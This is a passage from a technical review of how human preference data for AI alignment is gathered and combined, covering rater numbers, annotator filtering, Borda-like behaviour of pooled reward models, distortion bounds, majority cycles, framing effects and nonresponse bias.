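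To learn what the disagreement correlates with, Zhang and colleagues first ran a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four replies. For a prompt about coping with a loss, for example, one reply might appeal to religious faith and another offer secular comfort. Most prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, either traditional against secular values or economic and physical security against self-expression. In every country, some people leaned towards each combination of values.

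Part of that spread must be noise. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two contrasts, each person answered about seven prompts per contrast. Even if nobody had a lasting preference and everyone chose at random among the three replies written for the survey, people's average scores would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1. Correlating each person's scores on two halves of the prompts would show how much of the spread reflects lasting differences.

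The survey showed that the replies in earlier datasets were too similar, which is a more serious problem. When Zhang and colleagues took four replies from the same model, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed security values in 30%. Annotators who see four secular replies can't reveal whether they would have preferred a religious one. Asking more people would not help, as the formula for information in an earlier section implies. Asking the model for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, and the researchers used this approach to build Community Alignment.

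### How many raters are enough

Developers commonly collect three to five ratings per item. Recent studies recommend anything from two to 100, mainly because they measure different things.

Pandita and colleagues looked for the design that needs the fewest total ratings to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. In their simulations, the good model's answers came from the human raters in DICES-350, and the worse model had 30% of its answers randomly altered. The best design had 40 ratings per conversation when they compared the distributions of answers and ignored who gave them, and 100 when they tracked each rater across conversations. They tried no number larger than 100, so the true optimum in the second case could be higher.

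The total budget was 1,000 ratings in both cases, which explains much of the change. With tracking, the same people judge every conversation, so a design with 100 ratings per conversation covers ten conversations with 100 people, while one with 40 covers 25 conversations with 40 people. A strict rater is strict about every conversation, so averaging out her strictness takes more people, not more conversations. Without tracking, the simulation draws new raters for each conversation, so a design with 40 ratings per conversation acts like one with many more raters. The finding is partly about the total number of people, so a developer who can recruit different raters for each conversation doesn't necessarily need 100 for each.

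The increase from 40 to 100 also did not appear in every comparison. The best number rose from 80 to 100 when the worse model had only 20% of its answers altered, and it stayed at 40 when the researchers compared only the most popular answer to each conversation, with 30% altered. These figures are approximate because, above ten, the researchers tried only multiples of 20.

Their earlier paper, *Forest vs Tree*, analysed five datasets and treated the ratings of different items as independent. According to Pandita and colleagues' summary, having more than ten raters per item was enough to capture the full range of responses, with at most 1,000 ratings in total. Adding raters usually improved reliability more than adding items did.

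Broukhim and colleagues suggest using only two or three raters. In their study, 94 Americans compared pairs of replies from PRISM, as either text or audio, and each reply received eight to ten ratings. For text, a single rating had a reliability of 0.24, and the average of about nine had a reliability of 0.74. The Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching 0.90 would take about 28 ratings. But the winner of a comparison typically stopped changing after about three raters.

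This second result depends on treating the full panel's choice as the right answer, and the panel included the small groups of raters being compared with it. Even if all the ratings were normally distributed noise, one rater from a panel of nine would agree with the panel's winner about 61% of the time, because her own rating counts towards it. In the study, single raters matched the panel on 61% of text comparisons and 60% of audio comparisons. Comparing separate groups avoids this overlap. When the researchers randomly split the panels for a subset of 30 prompts into halves, the halves chose the same winner only about 55% of the time. Three raters can therefore match their own panel's choice even if their ratings are a poor guide to what another panel would choose.

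Reliability was higher partly because it reflects how well the ratings distinguish among all 200 replies, including between a good reply to one prompt and a bad reply to another. Choosing a winner requires ratings that distinguish two replies to the same prompt, which may be almost equally good.

How often raters agree also depends on how close the two replies are. The researchers sorted the prompts by the gap between an AI system's ratings of the two replies. Where the gap was widest, a single human rater matched the panel 76% to 78% of the time, well above what noise alone would produce. Where it was narrowest, the rate was 49% to 52%.

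The following calculation shows how much the required number depends on the question. It assumes independent raters drawn at random from a large population.

| Raters | Chance of finding the majority when opinion splits 80–20 | Chance of finding it when opinion splits 55–45 | Standard error of the share in a 55–45 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 55% | 50 points |
| 3 | 90% | 57% | 29 points |
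| 9 | 98% | 62% | 17 points |
| 99 | Nearly 100% | 84% | 5 points |

Three raters usually identify the majority's choice in an easy comparison, but they do little better than a single rater in a close one. A developer who wants to estimate the size of the minority needs dozens of raters, even for easy comparisons.

It would therefore make sense to assign more raters to divisive items, if one could identify them in advance. Zhang and Çöltekin (*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, 2026) trained models to predict from a comment's text how much people would disagree about whether it was offensive, hateful or toxic. The correlation between predicted and observed disagreement was 0.3 to 0.5. Most comments in two of the three datasets had only about four or five ratings, so the observed disagreement was noisy, which limits the correlation any model could reach.

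Zhang and Çöltekin also propose an Opposition Index, which measures whether raters fall into two camps:

index = 2 × (smaller of the shares at the low and high ends) × (1 − share in the middle)

One comment in their data criticised men who use insulting names for their girlfriends. Three raters called it inoffensive and two called it offensive, which gives an index of 0.8. The index would be the same whether the raters held firm opposing views or were all undecided. If one in five people holds a minority view, a sample of five raters will include none of them about a third of the time, and the index will miss the disagreement. Their models often underestimated the index for the most polarised comments, so a developer who relied on these predictions could assign too few raters to the comments that most need them.

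### Removing inconsistent answers

A developer can try removing bad ratings instead of collecting more. Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022), in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, tested this on tweets, news articles and Reddit comments that people had labelled with moral concerns such as harm, fairness or loyalty. One method removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and the other removed individual labels that didn't match the labels of similar texts. Removing mismatched labels improved a classifier's accuracy on all three datasets, but removing disputed texts clearly helped only with the tweets. Removing the same amount of data at random did not help.

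However, the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, which also made the test easier. Their results show that a model predicts the remaining labels better, but not that it would better predict a representative sample of people's views. One of their examples is a tweet that welcomed the arrest of police officers after the death of Freddie Gray. Annotators labelled it differently depending on whether they supported the police, so a filter that removed it would remove a political disagreement.

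Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out people instead of texts. They analysed PRISM and PluriHarms, another dataset of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the reversals may involve nearly even splits, where removing almost anyone could change the result. The shift in mean ratings is harder to dismiss, because if half of the annotators had been removed and all the means had moved in the same direction, the people removed would have differed from the others by about 26 points on average. They may have been careless, or they may have held different views and also found the questions harder.

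A filter can measure raters' consistency with themselves or their agreement with others, and these can give opposite results. Under a rule like OpenAI's 75% threshold, a candidate who shares the researchers' views but misreports her own on 20% of prompts by mistake would agree with them 80% of the time and pass. A candidate who makes no mistakes but holds the opposite view on 30% of prompts would agree only 70% of the time and fail, although her answers are more reliable evidence of what she thinks.

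Repeating some prompts would distinguish the two candidates. The careless one would contradict herself on 32% of the repeated prompts, or about six out of 20, and the other on none. The repeated prompts should be easy ones, because careful people also change their answers when the choice is close.

Giving inconsistent people less weight, instead of removing them, raises a similar problem. If a question has a correct answer and an annotator errs with probability *e*, the most accurate weighted vote gives her a weight of log((1 − *e*)/*e*). Someone who errs 5% of the time counts about twice as much as someone who errs 20% of the time. But suppose the question is about values, and the 55% of people who favour A slip 20% of the time while the 45% who favour B slip 5% of the time. A would get 46% of the vote without weighting and 32% with it. Weighting makes the error worse because it assumes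 that more consistent people are more likely to be right. Estimating each group's slip rate from repeated answers and correcting its share would keep everyone's views in the result.

Replacing human annotators with language models can reduce a minority's influence. Omar and colleagues developed a test that replaces one of three human answers per item with a model's answer and checks whether agreement falls too far. With the default instructions, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. On Scruples, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. In simulations with two camps, a model that followed the larger camp usually passed, but one that followed the smaller camp rarely did when the larger camp dominated the panel.

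Omar and colleagues designed their main test for judgements that annotators share. To represent different perspectives, they suggest running it separately within each group. Mokhberian and colleagues suggest filtering within demographic groups or giving priority to keeping minorities' answers. Both approaches require datasets that record which group each answer came from, and they protect only the groups that are recorded.

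## Combining people who disagree: what the aggregate represents

Adding raters and removing careless answers can make an estimate more precise, but neither settles whose view should prevail when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by one unit each, and 40% prefer B to A by five units each. A wins a majority vote, but averaging the preferences favors B by (0.4 × 5) − (0.6 × 1) = 1.4 units. Even with a million respondents, when sampling error would be negligible, the two rules would give different results.

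Counting individual answers would also pick B, because the minority who favour B answer more consistently. If the units are score gaps in a Bradley-Terry model, A receives only 44% of the answers even though 60% of people favour it.

Averaging also assumes that one unit of score matters equally to everyone, which choices can't establish. A fitted score gap also depends on how noisy a person's answers are, so the minority may care no more than the majority and only answer more consistently. If a unit for the minority is worth less than 0.3 of a unit for the majority, the average favours A.

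Wojtowicz and colleagues use a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to justify adding up people's scores. Harsanyi proved that society's score must be a weighted sum of individual scores if society's preferences follow the standard rules for choice under risk and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so giving everyone equal weight on a common scale is a further moral judgement.

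### A vote among 1.3 million models

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) combines the preferences of 1,303,778 Moral Machine users, who made 18,254,285 decisions, by fitting a separate model to each user and averaging the models into one. Each model has 23 weights. Twenty are for the number of characters of each type, and the other three are for the total number of characters, whether they are inside the car and whether they are crossing legally. In a dilemma, a self-driving car would use the averaged model to score the possible outcomes and choose the one with the highest score, since it would not have time to consult a million separate models.

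Each user gave about 14 answers, too few to estimate 23 weights. With so few answers, some set of weights usually predicts all of a user's answers correctly, and doubling those weights makes the answers even more probable under the model. The researchers used maximum likelihood, which in this case has no finite solution unless they limit the size of the weights, and the paper mentions no such limit. The size of a user's weights could therefore depend on when the computer stopped searching, and users with larger weights count for more in the average.

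Averaging over many people cancels some of the errors. The researchers simulated 20 voters with ten weights and 30 answers each, then compared the winner among five options under the estimated weights with the winner under the true weights. The two winners matched 84.3% of the time, and 89.3% with 40 voters. With 20 weights instead of ten, the match rate fell to 74.6%. The researchers concede that 14 answers may be too few and suggest estimating people's weights jointly, as Kim and colleagues did. They also describe a project with a Pittsburgh food charity that involved a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many gave as many as 100 answers, and their individual models predicted about 90% of their choices.

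The "voting" in the paper's title refers to a theorem about the averaged model. The theorem assumes that each voter values an option at its average score plus random noise, drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution for every option. The option with the highest average score then wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never leaves an option worse off for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the designers don't have to choose between them.

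But this imaginary electorate has no lasting disagreements, because its members share the same average scores and differ only by noise. The choice of voting rule stops mattering only because averaging has already resolved the disagreement among the real people. In the opening example, averaging gives B a lead of 1.4 units, so every such rule would pick B, whereas a majority vote among the real people would pick A.

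Noothigattu and colleagues report that their averaged model agreed with a vote among the 1.3 million fitted models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of dilemmas with ten. These accuracy figures don't measure how well the fitted models represent the users, and the researchers say they don't know what a vote among the actual users would have chosen.

Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that their system can arguably make "credible" decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises automating decisions with data that was collected to describe people's preferences. A larger sample would not answer either objection. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they are using the data for a new purpose, and they also question whether gender and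 profession should affect who lives.

### What one pooled model learns

Developers who use preference-based training usually skip the individual models and fit one Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a model ranks options by their Borda count. In an election, an option's Borda count goes up by one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Here, it is the average share of answers that an option wins against its rivals.

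Suppose 60% of people rank three options A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers without noise. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, so its Borda count, the average of the two, is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, which gives 70%. C's count is 20%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to both B and C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count.

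With unlimited data, the fitted scores in this example are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model's predictions are wrong for every pair:

| Comparison | People who choose the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can reproduce the real percentages. The fitting method matches each option's total number of wins instead, and B's total is high because it always beats C. Without C, A would score higher than B. Both groups rank C directly below B, as they might if C were a slightly worse copy of B. Adding slightly worse copies of a chatbot reply to the comparisons can therefore raise the original's score.

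The theorem assumes unlimited answers, equally common pairs and a separate score for every option. Real reward models use limited data and give similar replies similar scores, so they follow the Borda count only approximately. If some options appear more often, wins against them count for more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three replies and two equally large groups. Because two of the replies are nearly tied, raising the third reply's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses their ranking, even with unlimited data.

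The Borda count can also favour options that few people particularly like. In a Pew Research Center survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric car. Shirali and colleagues used the answers to estimate the preferences of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The answer that the Borda count ranked first was only the second or third preference of each group. Shirali and colleagues found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

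Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks options by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option. Response noise may roughly satisfy these conditions, but opposing moral views usually don't. For instance, someone who gives priority to the young will value every young patient more than the average person does.

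Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. The pooled model learns to mention the grant less, although the information matters far more to the students who need it. They also warn that giving full weight to strong preferences can be dangerous because it gives people with extreme views more influence.

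A better method of fitting the model would not solve this problem. In the three-option example, people would give the same answers whether the majority cared a great deal about A or hardly at all. Yet A would have the highest average utility if the majority cared enough, and B would if the minority cared much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

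### How far the result can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that people could have received twice as much utility on average.

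They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes them comparable across people, and that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same consistency *β*. The log-odds that a person chooses an option worth 1 to her over one worth 0 are equal to *β*. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*))

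They also prove that the distortion of the Borda count is at most the square of this number.

| *β* | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent answers make the guarantee worse, even though noise makes most other estimates less precise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people contradict themselves more often when their preferences are weak, so the frequency of contradictions indicates how strong a preference is. If everyone always chose the option they preferred, strong and weak preferences would produce the same answers.

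The proof uses an extreme population with *β* = 5, in which 2.5% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and each other option at 0.01. The small group almost always chooses A, and the rest choose it slightly less than half the time, so choices between any two options split 50–50. A's average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other option, but the answers contain no information about this difference, so any method can only guess which option is best.

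Several answers from each person could reveal A, because a few people would choose it nearly every time. Even then, Gölz and colleagues show that the limit applies to many voting rules, including the Borda count. It applies to any rule under which an option that loses head to head to every other option is no more likely to win than if the winner were picked at random.

A voting rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best possible guarantee. It chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the result in more than half of comparisons on average. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to chatbots. Standard RLHF can do much worse. Developers usually limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, and with that limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. The proof requires the replies that people compare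 to be very different from those the starting model usually writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when they are similar.

Real preferences may be much less extreme than these worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. With Nash learning, the group that lost most had an average distortion of 1.28, so its best single choice would have given it 28% more utility. People may disagree more about moral questions than about coffee.

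### Majorities that go in a circle

Majority voting doesn't use the strength of preferences, but it can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose people disagree about which consideration should come first in kidney allocation:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Waiting time | Years of life gained | Dependents |
| 35% | Years of life gained | Dependents | Waiting time |
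| 25% | Dependents | Waiting time | Years of life gained |

A majority of 65% prefer waiting time to years of life, 75% prefer years of life to dependents, and 60% prefer dependents to waiting time. Each person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. With these three rankings, this happens whenever no more than half of the people share any one ranking. A larger survey would only make the researchers more certain of the three majorities.

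A pooled Bradley-Terry model would rank years of life first because it has the highest Borda count (55%), even though 65% of people prefer waiting time to years of life. If the three groups were equal in size, all three considerations would get the same score, and the model would predict a 50–50 split for every pair, just as it would if nobody had a preference. The real split for each pair would be 67–33.

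Maximal lotteries would choose waiting time with 50% probability, dependents with 30% and years of life with 20%. This avoids favouring one majority over another, but if the hospital drew separately for each decision, the same two patients could get a different result on another day.

### When the data can reveal hidden groups

Researchers can account for opposing groups only if they know the groups exist, and anonymous comparisons may not reveal this. Suppose half of a population ranks three options in the order A, B, C, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so they look the same in anonymous pairwise comparisons. But if people choose the best of all three, nobody in the first population picks B and nobody in the second picks C.

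Saravanan and colleagues cite a paper by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, subtitled "The necessity of ternary preferences", on this advantage of richer answers. Researchers can also identify the groups from several paired comparisons per person, if they record who gave each answer.

Shirali and colleagues studied how developers can account for disagreement when they train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. If each comparison comes with a second one from the same person, developers can partly correct the error caused by pooling different people's answers. If every group answers every question, developers can learn the policy that maximises average utility, but they must use only the questions on which all the groups agree. The researchers prove that no direct method that also uses the other answers is guaranteed to find that policy.

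Keeping only the questions on which all groups agree can discard most of the data. If each group is equally likely to choose either of two replies, independently of the others, three groups all agree 25% of the time and ten groups all agree 0.2% of the time. Developers can avoid this loss by training separate reward models for individuals or groups, but that takes more compute and storage.

### The main alternatives

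The choice of rule changes the outcome in the opening example:

| Rule | Result | Does it compare strength of preference between people? |
|---|---|---|
| Average everyone's scores | B | Yes |
| Hold a majority vote | A | No |
| Follow a randomly chosen person | A 60% of the time, B 40% | No |
| Maximise the average but leave nobody worse off than a coin toss would | Coin toss | Yes, except for the coin-toss limit |
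| Use a separate model for each group | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | No |
| Report how views are distributed | No decision | No |

Shirali and colleagues defend averaging when one system has to serve everyone. Adding ten to all of one person's scores changes none of her predicted choices, but it can change who appears to be worst off. A rule that maximises the lowest score would therefore depend on arbitrary numbers. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the data. The proof does not show that averaging is fair to a group that loses on every question.

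Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the arbitrary numbers by measuring how much better or worse off each person is than if the system chose between the two options at random. A designer can then maximise the average gain while limiting how much anyone loses. If there is only one question and nobody is allowed to lose, the system has to toss a coin, as in the table. With many questions, each group can lose on some and gain on others that matter more to it.

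Researchers tested several aggregation rules on data from 2,387 Community Alignment annotators. Maximising average welfare, pooling answers as in RLHF, and following randomly chosen annotators each left some annotators worse off than random choice. Limiting individual losses protected these people but reduced average welfare, and stricter limits reduced it more. A small number of annotators accounted for the reduction. They may be a minority who need protection, but the analysis treats each person's fitted weights as their real values, so some may look unusual only because their weights are inaccurate.

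The same paper shows that a pooled model has the same average effect on people's welfare as a system that answers each question by copying a randomly chosen annotator. The result assumes that people's values are weighted sums of known features, that training questions resemble those in use, and that the model chooses at random with its fitted probabilities. It is compatible with the Borda result, which applies to a system that always picks the highest-scoring option. In both cases, developers influence the outcome through their choice of annotators. If 80% of annotators belong to one group, the pooled model will have the same average effect on welfare as a system that copies a member of that group 80% of the time.

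Following a randomly chosen person's preference gives people no reason to misreport their views, but the Borda count does. In the earlier three-option example, the 60% who favour A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win. But a random choice of person ignores how strongly people feel, so it may badly harm a small group to satisfy a majority's weak preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss in average welfare can be arbitrarily large, although it was limited in the four datasets they examined. On the Moral Machine and in Community Alignment, people often disagreed about which option was better. On kidneys and food donations, they differed mainly in how strong their preferences were, so the choice of rule should matter less there.

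Separate models avoid compromise where different people can receive different results, but covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no characteristics would take over a million models. Brodkey and colleagues developed a method that trains one policy to take account of each user's groups. It protects every group on a list, even when groups overlap. In their coffee study, it reduced the average distortion for the group that lost most from 1.28 to 1.08. Developers must choose the groups in advance, and small groups still require large samples. If a group makes up 1% of respondents, getting 1,000 answers from it takes about 100,000 in total.

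This approach suits chatbot replies better than kidney allocation, because two patients can't both receive the same kidney. Even for chatbots, Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better when shared standards of truth or safety matter more than individual preferences.

A developer can also report the disagreement instead of resolving it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to estimate a range of scores for each reply. They tested the models on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. This drop could reveal the conflict without labels showing which standard each annotator had used. But response noise also widens the range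 of scores, so a wide range doesn't prove that people hold opposing views.

The researchers then ranked replies by the low end of their estimated ranges. On prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, a standard model ranked the harmful reply above a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best new model. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, that new model was 66% accurate and the standard model was 68% accurate. Ranking by the low end is also an aggregation rule, and it gives extra influence to the people who like a reply least.

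Explicit voting makes the rule visible, so people can argue about it before they see the results. Deliberation also lets people hear one another's reasons before they vote. It could reduce the disagreement a rule has to resolve, since people sometimes change their minds while explaining their views, as some did in the interviews about kidney patients. But deliberation takes time, and a panel of 40 randomly chosen people would estimate an evenly split population's views with a standard error of about eight percentage points, even if its members didn't influence one another. Such a panel may be more useful for choosing an aggregation rule, which designers could then apply to a much larger survey. If its members disagreed about the rule, they would still need a way to choose one.

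## Errors that a larger sample does not remove

Recorded answers can be misleading before they are combined. The wording of a question can push many answers the same way, the people who respond can differ from those who don't, and a model can treat people's errors as evidence of their values. These are biases, so collecting more answers of the same kind makes the result more precise without correcting it.

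### How the question changes the answer

A survey writer can describe diverting a runaway trolley as killing one person or as saving five. Both descriptions are true, and psychologists call it a framing effect when people respond to them differently. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, traces the term to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that the way options are presented can affect people's choices even when the relevant information stays the same.

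Experiments usually give each description to a different group, so they don't show how many people the wording affects. Suppose 60% of the group given the first wording approve of an action, and 50% of the group given the second do. The wording might have changed the answers of only 10% of people. It might also have changed the answers of 90%, if 50% would approve only under the first wording and 40% only under the second.

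*Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) says that all earlier experiments on moral framing compared different people. It tested four types of framing effect by comparing the same people's answers under different framings, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. An experiment of this kind should also repeat some questions with the same wording, because not every changed answer is a framing effect. In the retests of sacrificial dilemmas, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint although the stories were the same.

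Recruiting experts is unlikely to help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that, for the dilemmas they tested, even a high level of academic expertise in philosophy did not seem to reduce the effects of framing or presentation order.

### Reversals between ways of asking

The method of asking can affect answers more than the wording does. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies with 719 participants in total. They compared killing one person directly and violently to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. The figures used here come from the team's 2023 conference poster, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, which covers a slightly different set of studies.

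In the first study, 305 people rated how right the actions were. When people saw only one kind of action, they rated direct killing to save 100 people at 0.13 on average and indirect killing to save five at 1.32. When people saw both actions on the same page, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. This change is statistically significant, but the difference of 0.09 when people saw both is tiny compared with standard deviations of about 2.9. The study is therefore better evidence that seeing both actions removed the preference for indirect killing than that it reversed it.

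Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the two actions with one number of lives missing and filled in the number that would make the actions equally right. A participant who writes that direct killing would have to save 40 people to be as acceptable as indirect killing that saves five implies that direct killing to save 100 is better than indirect killing to save five. Landy and colleagues compared these implied preferences with people's choices and ratings. The last column below gives the effect size in standard deviations.

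| Comparison | Participants | Favoured direct killing when choosing or rating | Favoured it when matching | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing or matching, different people | 97 | 60% | 92% | 1.26 |
| Rating or matching, different people | 93 | 53% | 93% | 1.45 |
| Both methods, same people two weeks apart | 134 | 53% | 86% | 0.81 |

The percentages are averages across pairs of actions. In the last study, the averages are 33 points apart, so people's preferences must have differed between methods in at least 33% of cases. Response noise of the same size in both sessions would not move the average in one direction. But direct killing got more than half of the judgements under every method in the table, so the reversals in individual judgements did not change the majority's verdict.

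A model fitted to these answers would still depend on whether the researchers used choices or matching. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 60% share from choices corresponds to a score gap of 0.4, and the 92% share from matching to a gap of 2.4. The same moral comparison would therefore look six times as decisive with matching. With a million participants, the researchers could estimate both gaps very accurately, but they still wouldn't know which one to use.

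The matching task may distort people's answers. A participant who thinks that no number of lives could justify a violent killing cannot answer honestly with a number, and any number below 100 counts as support for the killing. A similar problem may affect another study on the poster, in which people said how many lives would have to be at stake to make direct killing right. Their answers implied that saving 50 lives justified direct killing in 93% of scenarios, while people who answered yes or no approved of it in 67%. Alternatively, people who choose between two actions may react to the violence and pay too little attention to the numbers. Both explanations are plausible, and choosing between them requires a view about which answers are mistakes.

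The pattern extends to medicine. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked 500 people in three studies to compare a more effective treatment with one that gave patients a better quality of life. People gave more priority to effectiveness when matching than when choosing or rating, and also when they saw the treatments together instead of one after the other. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) describes attraction effects in ethical choices, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular.

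### Are these effects large enough to matter?

Philosophers have debated framing effects mostly because moral theories often rely on intuitions about cases. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects make those intuitions unreliable. Demaree-Cotton replied that intuitions can be reliable enough to use without being perfectly reliable, and that the evidence does not show they are unreliable enough to cause trouble.

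Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, accepts that people may mostly keep the same intuitions when the framing changes, but points out that framing also affects how strong those intuitions are. This may matter little to a philosopher who only asks whether an act is wrong, but it is more serious for a model that estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose an option. If a new wording reduces support for an option from 88% to 73%, the majority still favors it, but the fitted score gap falls from 2 to 1.

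Which errors matter most depends on the size of the survey. With 100 respondents, the standard error is five percentage points, which is larger than a framing effect of three points. With 10,000, the standard error falls to half a point, and the same framing effect is six times as large. Demaree-Cotton's reply can therefore be right about everyday moral judgement even if framing effects are still a problem for someone who wants a precise estimate.

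Researchers can reduce their dependence on one wording by averaging results across several. This works to the extent that the wordings bias answers in different directions. Adding more wordings that all describe deaths rather than survivors would not help.

### Letting people compare their own answers

People may also correct some inconsistencies if they get the chance. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They gave the two cases different ratings in 62% of pairs. Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, another saw each pair together, and a third saw each pair together after reviewing their earlier answers and saying whether those were consistent.

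| Second round | Average difference before | Average difference after | Inconsistent pairs that became fully consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 1.02 points | 0.74 points | 38% |
| Cases together | 1.02 points | 0.60 points | 52% |
| Cases together, after a consistency question | 1.05 points | 0.56 points | 51% |

Some of the original inconsistencies were probably response noise, since about half of the ratings in the dilemma retests changed when the same question was repeated. But equal noise in both rounds would have left the average difference unchanged, so people in all three groups became more consistent. Showing the cases together had a statistically significant benefit, but the further benefit of asking about consistency was too small to distinguish from chance.

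Reconsidered answers may be a better basis for a model than first reactions, and the extra questions take little effort to ask. But more consistent answers aren't necessarily better, because a participant can make two ratings match by changing the better one. Many people also left their inconsistencies in place, including some who had acknowledged them.

### When the wrong people answer

A survey with perfect questions still gives a wrong result if people's willingness to respond depends on their views. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for the resulting error. If a fraction *f* of the population responds, then

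sample average − population average = correlation × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much answers vary across the population. The correlation is between whether a person responds and what their answer is or would have been. It is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to respond.

The derivation assigns each person a 1 if they respond and a 0 if they don't. The average answer among respondents differs from the population average by the covariance between these numbers and the answers, divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the ones and zeros is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing by *f* gives the formula, which requires no assumption about how people came to respond.

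Meng's main example is the 2016 American presidential election. He makes a rough guess that all the polls together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To estimate the correlation, he compares a large election survey with the actual result, and gets about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. In a race with an even split, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the error is

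0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = 0.025

With 2.3 million responses, the polls would underestimate Trump's share by 2.5 percentage points, which equals the standard error of a random sample of 400 people. Treating the responses as a random sample would give a standard error of 0.03 points, about 75 times smaller than the actual error.

In a random sample from 231 million voters, the correlation between responding and supporting Trump is typically about 0.00007 in size. It would reach 0.005 if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else responded. This small difference in response rates would make Trump's supporters 47.5% of the respondents instead of 50%.

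We can restate the result without the correlation. It depends on the difference between the two sides' response rates, divided by the average rate. In the election example, this ratio is 0.1/1, or 10%.

| Relative difference in response rates | Error when opinion is evenly split | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25 points | 40,000 |
| 5% | 1.25 points | 1,600 |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 400 |
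| 20% | 5 points | 100 |

If the relative difference in willingness to answer stays at 10%, the error stays at 2.5 points whether a thousand people respond or a hundred million. Meng calls this danger a paradox, because more data makes people surer of a wrong estimate. More responses reduce the error only if they come disproportionately from the less willing side.

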